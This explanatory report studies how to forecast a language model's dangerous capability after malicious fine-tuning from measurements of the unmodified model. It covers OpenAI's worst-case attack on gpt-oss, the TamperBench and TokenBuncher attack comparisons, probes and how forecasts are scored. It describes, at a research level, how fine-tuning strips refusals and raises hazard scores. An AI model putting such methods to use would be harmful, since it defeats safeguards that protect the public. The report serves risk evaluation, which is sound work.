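# Predicting how dangerous a language model could become after fine-tuning from measurements of the unmodified model

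## Why a model's score before fine-tuning does not show its risk after it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law and programming. The company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens (*Inkling*, 2026). In post-training, developers use much less data, chosen with more care, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. This includes teaching it to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a pathogen more dangerous.

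Post-training mainly uses two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so anyone who can update the weights can use either method, including for purposes the developer did not intend.

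Fine-tuning can also take fairly little memory. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and takes a lot of memory, so many people train low-rank adapters instead. They freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the user trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and runs the model with W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A have 131,072 numbers to train, 1/128 of the roughly 16.8 million in W that full fine-tuning would train.

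An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced one with 816 billion weights that runs on Apple desktop machines. Training a model of that size takes more hardware than running it, but fine-tuning services rent out the hardware and handle the engineering. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) described one such service, Tinker, in which the customer writes a few simple Python calls while Thinking Machines manages the processors and saves the results. A service can monitor what its customers train on, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that once weights are downloaded, the developer can neither monitor their use nor recall the copies.

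Developers normally run safety tests on the unmodified model, meaning the model as they would release it, before anyone else changes its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), written by OpenAI researchers as they prepared to release the open-weight model gpt-oss, describes this as the "one key flaw" of the usual evaluations. An attacker can change the model through malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove refusals, raise hazardous capability, or both. The score that matters for a release decision is the one the model can reach after this training.

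### Where the extra points come from

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a hazardous task in three ways, and all three may occur at once in a single training run.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it gives answers it already knew but had declined to give. This takes little effort. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone even state-of-the-art safety training, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the concern.

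Refusals can greatly change a test result even when the underlying model is the same. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of a closed OpenAI model, all built on the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) but with different safeguards. An early variant with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. A tester who saw only the updated variant would have learned a good deal about its safeguards but almost nothing about the model's ability.

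The second route is elicitation. The model complies with the request but performs below its ability, perhaps because it answers in the wrong format, stops reasoning too early or uses its tools badly. A little training on solved examples can fix these habits without teaching the model any biology or hacking. Casper and colleagues call such gains "capability overhangs". They note that few-shot fine-tuning (training on a handful of examples) has lifted models well above their advertised abilities, and say that the overhangs of open-weight models are poorly understood.

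The remaining case is new learning, in which the attacker trains the model on material it never absorbed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* distinguishes this from refusal removal and treats direct training on the unsafe material, in its case papers on biological risk, as the more potent attack. New learning should matter most for models whose developers filtered hazardous text out of pre-training, since those models have more left to learn.

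The distinction matters because there is no reason to expect the three gains to be correlated across models. The table gives invented scores for two models on 100 short-answer questions about a hazardous subject.

| Stage of the attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 10 | 10 |
| After refusal removal | 55 | 15 |
| After elicitation | 62 | 35 |
| After training on specialist material | 66 | 64 |

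Models A and B look equally harmless as released. A tester who suppresses their refusals would rate A as far more dangerous than B, which is accurate if an attacker does nothing more. But an attacker with good data and enough computing power could make the two models nearly equally dangerous, so the tester's rating would badly understate the risk from B.

A forecast therefore needs different evidence for each kind of gain. For refusal removal, it needs only a measurement that refusals don't affect, such as one of the model's internal activity rather than its replies. For elicitation, evaluators can try to bring out the ability without fine-tuning, for example by putting worked examples in the prompt or allowing many attempts at the same question. New learning is harder to forecast because the missing facts may be entirely absent from the unmodified model. The forecast then has to rely on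 indirect signs of how quickly the model would learn them, such as its general ability or its familiarity with related subjects.

Adding a fixed correction to the score will not work either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. If so, a correction that was accurate for one model would be too small for a larger one.

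### The ceiling depends on the attacker

Tse and colleagues want evaluators to judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. They describe four kinds of actor. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers have a single computing node and off-the-shelf tools, including low-rank adapters. Professional teams can carry out full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors have money, private data and computing power comparable to the model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it, after which an ordinary user only has to download the result.

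This is why any forecast has to state an attack budget, which is the data, computing power and expertise the attacker is assumed to have. The fine-tuned ceiling is the best score on a hazardous task that an attacker with that budget could reach by fine-tuning the model. Without a budget, the ceiling is meaningless as a measure of this model's risk, because an attacker with unlimited means could train a model from scratch instead.

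In a full test, evaluators measure the ceiling directly by carrying out the attack themselves at the assumed budget. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary evaluations give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour and that simulated attacks give "tighter upper bounds". The latter claim is overstated, because a simulated attack shows what one team achieved with one recipe, and a better recipe might go further. Its result is still much closer to the ceiling than that of a test on the released model, which may mostly measure how well the model refuses. Casper and colleagues also worry that if nobody tests modified models, a developer can improve its results with superficial safeguards.

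### What the hazard scores measure

Evaluators cannot responsibly test a model by having it help build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Evaluators often score WMDP by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, without asking it to write anything, so refusals have little chance to lower the score. Fine-tuning should therefore raise these scores mostly through elicitation and new learning, whereas refusal removal can account for much of the gain on a test with written answers.

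Virology troubleshooting tests measure practical knowledge. Each question describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out what to change. This draws on experience that scientists gain in the lab and seldom write down. Capture-the-flag exercises, which come from security competitions, test a model's ability to act. The model works on a deliberately vulnerable program or system and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI used these exercises both to train and to test gpt-oss for its worst-case study.

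Each of these tests is an incomplete measure of real-world capability. Recognising the right option among four is easier than producing it, and a correct diagnosis on paper does not provide the manual skill or materials needed to act on it. A capture-the-flag exercise has a guaranteed solution and usually no defender fighting back. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes safety testing in general as "an imperfect but essential proxy for real-world capability in dangerous domains", which seems about right. Even a perfect forecast of the model's highest score after fine-tuning would therefore predict only a benchmark result, and linking that result to actual harm would take a further argument.

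### Why not just run the attack every time?

Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning attacks vary in learning rate, number of steps, training algorithm and above all data, whose contents strongly affect the outcome. They add that defences that hold against one attack fail against another, and that nobody yet knows which configurations a tester can safely skip. Testing every combination of five datasets, five learning rates, four training lengths and two algorithms would take 200 runs for one model. That excludes the other modifications they list, such as pruning (deleting weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

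Platforms such as Hugging Face host thousands of models, and new ones arrive all the time. Fine-tuning each one as a test takes far more compute than asking it questions. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected components after any material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools or mode of release, which would require even more testing.

It is also hard to fit a search through hundreds of fine-tuning runs into the short time available for testing before a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. When Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) appeared on November 5, the company planned to publish the weights the following week, once external safety testing was complete.

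In practice developers have mostly not run the attack at all. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, and gpt-oss was again the only one with any mention of tests on tampered versions. (They caution that silence in a report does not prove that a developer did nothing.)

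At least two developers have now reported such a test. Before publishing the weights of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026, Thinking Machines ran what it calls "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities" and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It is doubtful that the Inkling models belong in a count of frontier models, since the company itself says they are not the most capable at the frontier. It is also unclear how close the study came to the ceiling. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" intended to estimate latent capability in weapons-related and cyber domains. Such variants capture refusal removal and perhaps some elicitation, but they would miss most of what an attacker could add by training on new material. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security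 partners evaluated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its weights were made public, but this is staged access and not in itself a fine-tuning test.

A rough forecast that takes little compute would still be useful, because evaluators could use it to choose which models get their few full tests. For that purpose, it may only need to rank models correctly. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a signal correctly picks which of two models will score higher after fine-tuning. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a signal that gets 36 of them right has a pairwise accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. To decide whether a particular model is safe to release, an evaluator needs to know the highest score it could reach after fine-tuning, not just its rank.

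The question, then, is whether cheap measurements of an unmodified model can forecast how well it will do on hazardous tasks after an attacker with a stated budget has fine-tuned it. A signal is any measurement used for such a forecast. The candidates are:

- Probes: small classifiers or regressions trained on a model's internal activations while its weights stay fixed.
- Domain loss: how badly the model predicts held-out text from one subject, as average negative log-probability; perplexity is its exponential.
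- Few-shot and many-shot performance: the score when the prompt holds a few, or hundreds of, solved examples.
- Pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.
- Answer ranking: how high the model places the correct answer among the alternatives, by its own probabilities, even if it would not have written that answer.
- Observational scaling laws: curves fitted across existing models that predict a hard-to-measure score from easily measured ones.
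- Short fine-tuning runs: small trial attacks whose early results stand in for the full test (strictly speaking these do modify the model, but at a fraction of the cost).

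## What a full malicious fine-tuning test measures and costs

Write M for the unmodified model, b for the attack budget, and A(b) for the set of all attacks that b can pay for. An attack, a, fixes everything the attacker gets to choose. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode, lists the data, the training objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are over the run) and the number of updates. If a(M) is the model after the attack and S is its score on a hazardous task, the fine-tuned ceiling is

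C(M, b) = max S(a(M)), taken over every a in A(b).

S must also specify which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and who grades the answers. Leaving the model unchanged counts as an attack that uses none of the budget, so the ceiling can't be lower than the released model's score. The ceiling also can't fall as the budget grows.

A full test covers only a small part of A(b), so its best score is a lower bound on C. More runs can raise the bound, but no number of runs can show that it equals C.

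Noise tends to inflate the best run's score. Suppose an evaluator scores 40 runs on 500 questions each, and every run has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will on average be nearly five points too high. Evaluators usually correct for this by choosing the best run on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

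### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The best-documented full test is probably the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

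That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

The attack used mostly reinforcement learning, on the same internal software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with minor changes to the settings the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The biology attack also trained the model to browse the web, and trained it on a mixture of public question sets, data from experts, and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. The public sets included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, so WMDP was no longer a fair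 test of this model. For the cybersecurity attack, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biggest change was in biology, on a test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. The test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a model grades them against a rubric. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure its knowledge. During the attack, its score rose past the expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI reports that even the versions with only their refusals removed could put together information on every stage, which means much of the ability was there before any biology training.

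The released model refused few questions on the other biology tests, so their scores are a better measure of ability. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers. On ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a published laboratory procedure, no model reached the median expert's 42%, even though the attack had included data aimed at this skill. All the models also scored below the 36.4% expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a similar test built from unpublished procedures.

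Cybersecurity training improved the model very little, and the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues point out that the released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Supervised training on successful solutions and a scheme for choosing among candidate next steps each added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. No model solved any of the five simulated networks unaided.

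So the released model's score would have predicted its fine-tuned score very well in cybersecurity but very poorly on the free-response biology test, even though the model and attacker were the same.

The study compared these results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on every internal biology test except the one on tacit knowledge, where it scored one point higher. That gap means little, and o3 scored highest on that test too in the model card, which covers the release version rather than the slightly earlier checkpoint used in the study. On professional hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. On four further biology tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the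 same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model given a browser.

Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models that they did not fine-tune. In the internal biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss also had a browser and the other three did not. When models refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and repeated sampling. This comparison was reasonable for OpenAI's purpose of finding out how much the release would add to what open models already offered, because fine-tuning the other models could only have raised their scores and made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. But it does not show which of the four models would be the most dangerous after the same malicious fine-tuning, and a forecaster would want to check predictions against that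 ranking.

The study also applied part of the attack to o4-mini, a closed model with general benchmark scores similar to those of gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and had also cut several biology-related datasets by about half, a cut it had not made for o4-mini. After o4-mini went through the same refusal-removal training as gpt-oss, the two models also had similar biology scores. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get no easy improvement from training gpt-oss on more biology text. This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models and about half of each reduced dataset remained. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might add more than reinforcement learning did. For forecasting, the comparison hints that general ability was a decent guide to biology scores for these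 two models.

It is unclear how close the attack came to the ceiling. It used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers lack, but it had fairly little training data and basic tools, and the cybersecurity set contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR (2025), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the weights.

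OpenAI later used the result as a forecast. When it fine-tuned the gpt-oss models into content classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard, it judged that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because the new training included no extra biological or cybersecurity data. That seems sensible, but OpenAI inferred the new models' worst-case capabilities rather than measuring them.

### The same model under different attacks

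Running many recipes on the same models helps show how much a full test depends on the recipe. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, including two on harmless data, and for each of these it searched 40 combinations of settings per model. It scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. This measures willingness and fluency far more than hazardous skill, so the numbers below are evidence about how well the attacks remove refusals.

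Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Across models, the six malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged a seemingly narrow 0.76 to 0.84, but each figure already reflects a search over settings. The strongest attack on average was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt attached. It gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, so running it alone would have underestimated the worst-case scores of the other seven.

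Weak attacks can badly understate how dangerous a model could become. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster, which they had tuned against a limited attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. Under that attack, the defended model scored 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended one, and would have appeared to be one of the safest models in the study. Under the full-strength attack, it scored at least 0.82.

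More data also helped the attacker. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7, with similar damage to general ability. Scores also depend on the grader. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks when a general-purpose language model applied the scoring rubric, and 0.62 when a smaller model trained for grading scored the same attacks.

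Testers must also decide whether to count attacks that break the model. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. *TamperBench* therefore counts only runs that lose no more than a tenth of the original MMLU-Pro score. *A Few Steps Further* likewise defines an attack as successful only if the model complies and is still useful. This condition matters most for tests of compliance, because a broken model mostly gives wrong answers on a test of hazardous skill and so scores poorly anyway.

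All of the *TamperBench* fine-tuning attacks use supervised training, which may not be an attacker's best option. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on three small models, using about the same amount of compute for each method. Its hazardous test rewrites WMDP questions so that the user openly states a malicious purpose, but leaves the correct option unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any attack, after supervised fine-tuning at three learning rates, and after reinforcement learning.

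| Model | Unmodified | Supervised, low rate | Supervised, middle rate | Supervised, high rate | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.49 | 41.96 | 42.33 | 36.16 | 49.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.96 | 30.35 | 52.08 | 11.80 | 65.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.55 | 29.76 | 24.24 | 25.22 | 50.14 |

The unmodified models scored around 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they refused some questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 11.80% to 52.08% depending only on the learning rate. An evaluator who tried only the highest rate would have concluded that the attack made the model slightly less dangerous.

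Reinforcement learning did best on all three models, but it probably taught them little or no new science. The training requests came from a general collection of unsafe questions, and the reward was for harmful answers, whether or not they were correct. It more likely did best because it removed refusals while damaging the models' abilities less than supervised training did. At the middle learning rate, supervised training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.4% to 33.2%, whereas reinforcement learning left it at 89.2%. An attacker who also trained on specialist material might get a higher score, but this experiment didn't test that.

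### What the test costs

A single attack on a small model takes little compute. Feng and colleagues needed 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours per run (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) on models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Searching for the best attack takes much more. The *TamperBench* protocol requires 320 fine-tuning runs per model, with 40 settings for each of eight attacks. If each run took as long as Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, the search would take about 530 GPU-hours for one small model. Hossain and colleagues cut the search to 30 settings and one or two attacks when they moved up to models of 32 and 70 billion weights.

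Repeating a search of that size on a frontier model would be too expensive at the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. If one thorough attack cost $1 million, 320 would cost $320 million. A full test of a large model therefore consists of a few expensive attempts guided by expert judgement, and large collections of fine-tuned results tend to come from small models.

A full test requires expert labor and access to the model's weights, as well as computing power. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had PhD scientists write up 52 procedures they had used in the lab, and had 12 other experts take the test to set a human baseline. Another 19 experts took ProtocolQA. Evaluators can reuse such tests on later models, but must keep them out of the training data. Evaluators also need the weights, or a developer willing to run the attack for them, so Tse and colleagues want audits of open-weight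 models to include full access to weights and internal states.

### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

Errors in the full test limit how well any signal can appear to predict its results. Suppose two teams each run the test on the same set of models, and their results correlate at 0.64. If each team's errors are independent of the other's and of the signal's, even a signal that perfectly matched the models' true differences would correlate with one team's results at only √0.64, or 0.8. When a signal correlates imperfectly with the results, errors in the test may be part of the reason.

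The choice of outcome also limits what a test can show. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues compared changes in different safety scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put everything in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Changes in StrongREJECT correlated at 0.71 with changes in one other measure of harmful compliance and at only 0.54 with changes in another. A signal that ranked the StrongREJECT changes perfectly would therefore correlate at 0.54 with changes in that second measure. Changes in general ability and in StrongREJECT correlated at −0.39, so a forecast of one can't replace a forecast of the other.

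If an evaluator only wants to rank models for full testing, forecasts can be scored by either pairwise accuracy or rank correlation. The TokenBuncher results give a small worked example, although three models are far too few to judge any signal. Before the attack, the order from highest to lowest was Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B. After reinforcement learning, it was Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-3B. The original order gets one of the three pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 33%, which is worse than guessing. With no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here the differences are 2, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

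One of the two misordered pairs, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, differed by only 0.16 points after the attack. Pairwise accuracy gives that mistake the same weight as misordering two models 15 points apart, so it helps to also check a signal's accuracy on pairs that differ by more than the noise.

Forecasts of the score itself are usually judged by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which is measured in points. If an evaluator used each model's best supervised result in the table to forecast its result after reinforcement learning, the forecasts would be too low by 7.65, 13.26 and 20.38 points, giving a root-mean-square error of about 14.7. Adding the average shortfall of 13.8 points to every forecast would cut the error to about 5.2, but that figure probably understates the error on other models, because the correction comes from the same three models. A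 better test would fit the correction on some models and measure the error on others. The ranking is the same with or without the correction, so a signal can rank models well while greatly underestimating all their scores.

For a release decision, the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the model will cross a threshold. A missed crossing is a model that was forecast to stay below the threshold but scores above it in the full test, and a false alarm is the reverse. With an invented threshold of 50%, the uncorrected forecasts above would catch Qwen2.5-7B, miss Ministral-8B and raise no false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor summary of these errors. If five models in a hundred cross the threshold, a forecaster who calls every model safe is right 95% of the time but misses all five.

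A more cautious alarm catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a root-mean-square error of 5 points. To have only a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold, the evaluator must set the alarm 8.2 points below the threshold. This margin covers only the forecast's error in predicting the full test's result. The evaluator needs a further margin for any additional capability a better attack would have found, and repeating the same fine-tuning recipe can't show how large that margin should be.

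Checking such forecasts also requires a known threshold. METR reports that OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological and chemical capability but did not share them or the reasoning behind them with the reviewers. Outsiders can compare a forecast for gpt-oss with its published scores, but they can't work out how close the model came to OpenAI's thresholds.

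## Probes that read domain knowledge from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier whose only input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. If a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones about virology, then the activations carry information about virology. Because the probe doesn't use the model's replies, refusals and poor answering habits don't lower its score.

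### How to train a probe

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Call this list of numbers h. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training chooses w and b, 4,097 numbers in total, so that p is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The model's eight billion parameters stay fixed. To predict a quantity such as measured lethality, evaluators use w·h + b directly, which is ordinary linear regression.

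*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, describes a typical method. For each question, the researchers take one correct answer and one wrong answer, preferably written by the model itself. They run each question-answer pair through the model and record h for the last token at every layer. They then train a separate classifier for each layer and choose the layer whose classifier does best on a development set, a group of questions reserved for that choice. They score the chosen classifier on test questions that weren't used to train the classifiers or choose the layer.

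Researchers often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher p than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The development set is needed because the best of 32 test scores is partly luck. That luck sometimes makes little difference. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) chose the layer using only training data, and their AUC was within 0.001 of the result without this precaution. But they had 1,200 examples, and the problem is worse with a few dozen.

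Probes may not need many labels. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers. Labels on hazardous subjects are harder to get, because experts have to write them and some are too sensitive to publish. Public questions may be an adequate substitute, because two models in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 that the developers had withheld as especially hazardous.

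### Why a high score might predict gains from fine-tuning

Villuri and colleagues describe a model that answered much less accurately than its activations would allow. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. When the researchers corrected for the model's bias towards YES with a single number, accuracy rose to 81%. Fine-tuning should be able to make the same correction easily, and an evaluator who had seen only the 50% accuracy would not have expected the improvement.

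This could largely have been discovered without a probe. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each candidate a score, and the difference between the scores for YES and NO alone had an AUC of 0.89. For the 8-billion-weight model in the same family, the AUCs were 0.980 for the score difference and 0.989 for the probe. Two other studies also found small gains from using activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to output-based information raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by about 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correct answers beat forecasts made from the prompt alone by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise.

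Probes have a bigger advantage when a model has to recall a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. On average, the probe did 40% better than the best method based on the models' output probabilities, but the advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

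So a probe probably adds little to the score evaluators already have from a hazard test that compares the probabilities of four options, but it looks more useful for tests with written answers. The difference between Gemma and Llama also suggests that two models with similar written scores could have different amounts of knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap before fine-tuning, so their results can't confirm this.

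Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning builds on what a probe detects. Zhou and Srikumar studied small language models on harmless tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021). Examples with the same label tended to form clusters in the activations, and fine-tuning pushed clusters with different labels further apart while largely preserving their relative positions. If larger models behave the same way, a probe that separates the clusters before fine-tuning has detected structure that fine-tuning will build on.

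### A test on 25 models

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) tested directly whether probe scores predict fine-tuned scores. It used 25 models, all small by today's standards, and only harmless tasks. Five of the models were the pre-trained RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get the other 20, Zhu and colleagues deliberately damaged copies of four of these by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 steps.

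They fine-tuned every model on six tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Separately, they trained probes for seven properties of sentences, such as tense, at each of the 12 layers, which gave 84 probe scores per model. They then fitted a regression across the models:

fine-tuned score ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + θ₃s₃,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are three of the 84 probe scores. In each round, they fitted the regression on four-fifths of the models and measured its error on the rest. The baseline was the same regression with random numbers in place of probe scores. With the best three probe scores, the root-mean-square error was 42% to 81% lower than the baseline, depending on the task. Probing took 0.7 GPU-hours plus 1.3 hours on ordinary processors, compared with about 30 GPU-hours for fine-tuning.

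Searching for the best three scores makes the result look better than it is. For each task, Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, then reported the lowest error on the same 25 models. The baseline had no such search. By a rough calculation, searching 84 columns of random noise this way would cut the error by about a third. The 42% reduction for judging whether one sentence implies another is therefore unimpressive, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the 81% reduction for judging whether a sentence answers a question.

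Zhu and colleagues also tried regressions that needed no search, using the scores from all 12 layers for a single property. Averaged over the six tasks, these had 38% to 43% less error than the baseline. But the baseline was very weak, because it was a regression on 12 columns of random numbers and only 20 models, which overfits badly. If the random numbers are normally distributed, the baseline's error should be about 1.7 times the error from predicting the average fine-tuned score for every model. A 40% reduction would roughly match the error from predicting the average.

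A few of these regressions did much better. Probes for tense cut the error by 76% on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. However, RoBERTa and its damaged copies scored above 90% on this task after fine-tuning, while most other models scored around 80%, so a regression could do well just by separating RoBERTa and its copies from the other models, especially if its training data included some of the copies. Zhu and colleagues checked whether three probe scores could identify a model's original family. The best accuracy was 8%, compared with 24% from always guessing RoBERTa, and they concluded that the copies were sufficiently distinct. Accuracy so far below that baseline is odd, and it may reflect how they split the data more than any real difference between the copies.

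The damaged models also make forecasting easier than it is for evaluators, who have to compare healthy models from competing developers. On some tasks, more damage led to clearly lower fine-tuned scores, so a signal that only detects damage would look predictive. A better test would fix the probe scores in advance and leave out whole model families when measuring the error. It would also need hazardous tasks, since the study doesn't show that a probe for tense, or even one for biology, can forecast a score on WMDP.

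### The Evo 2 case

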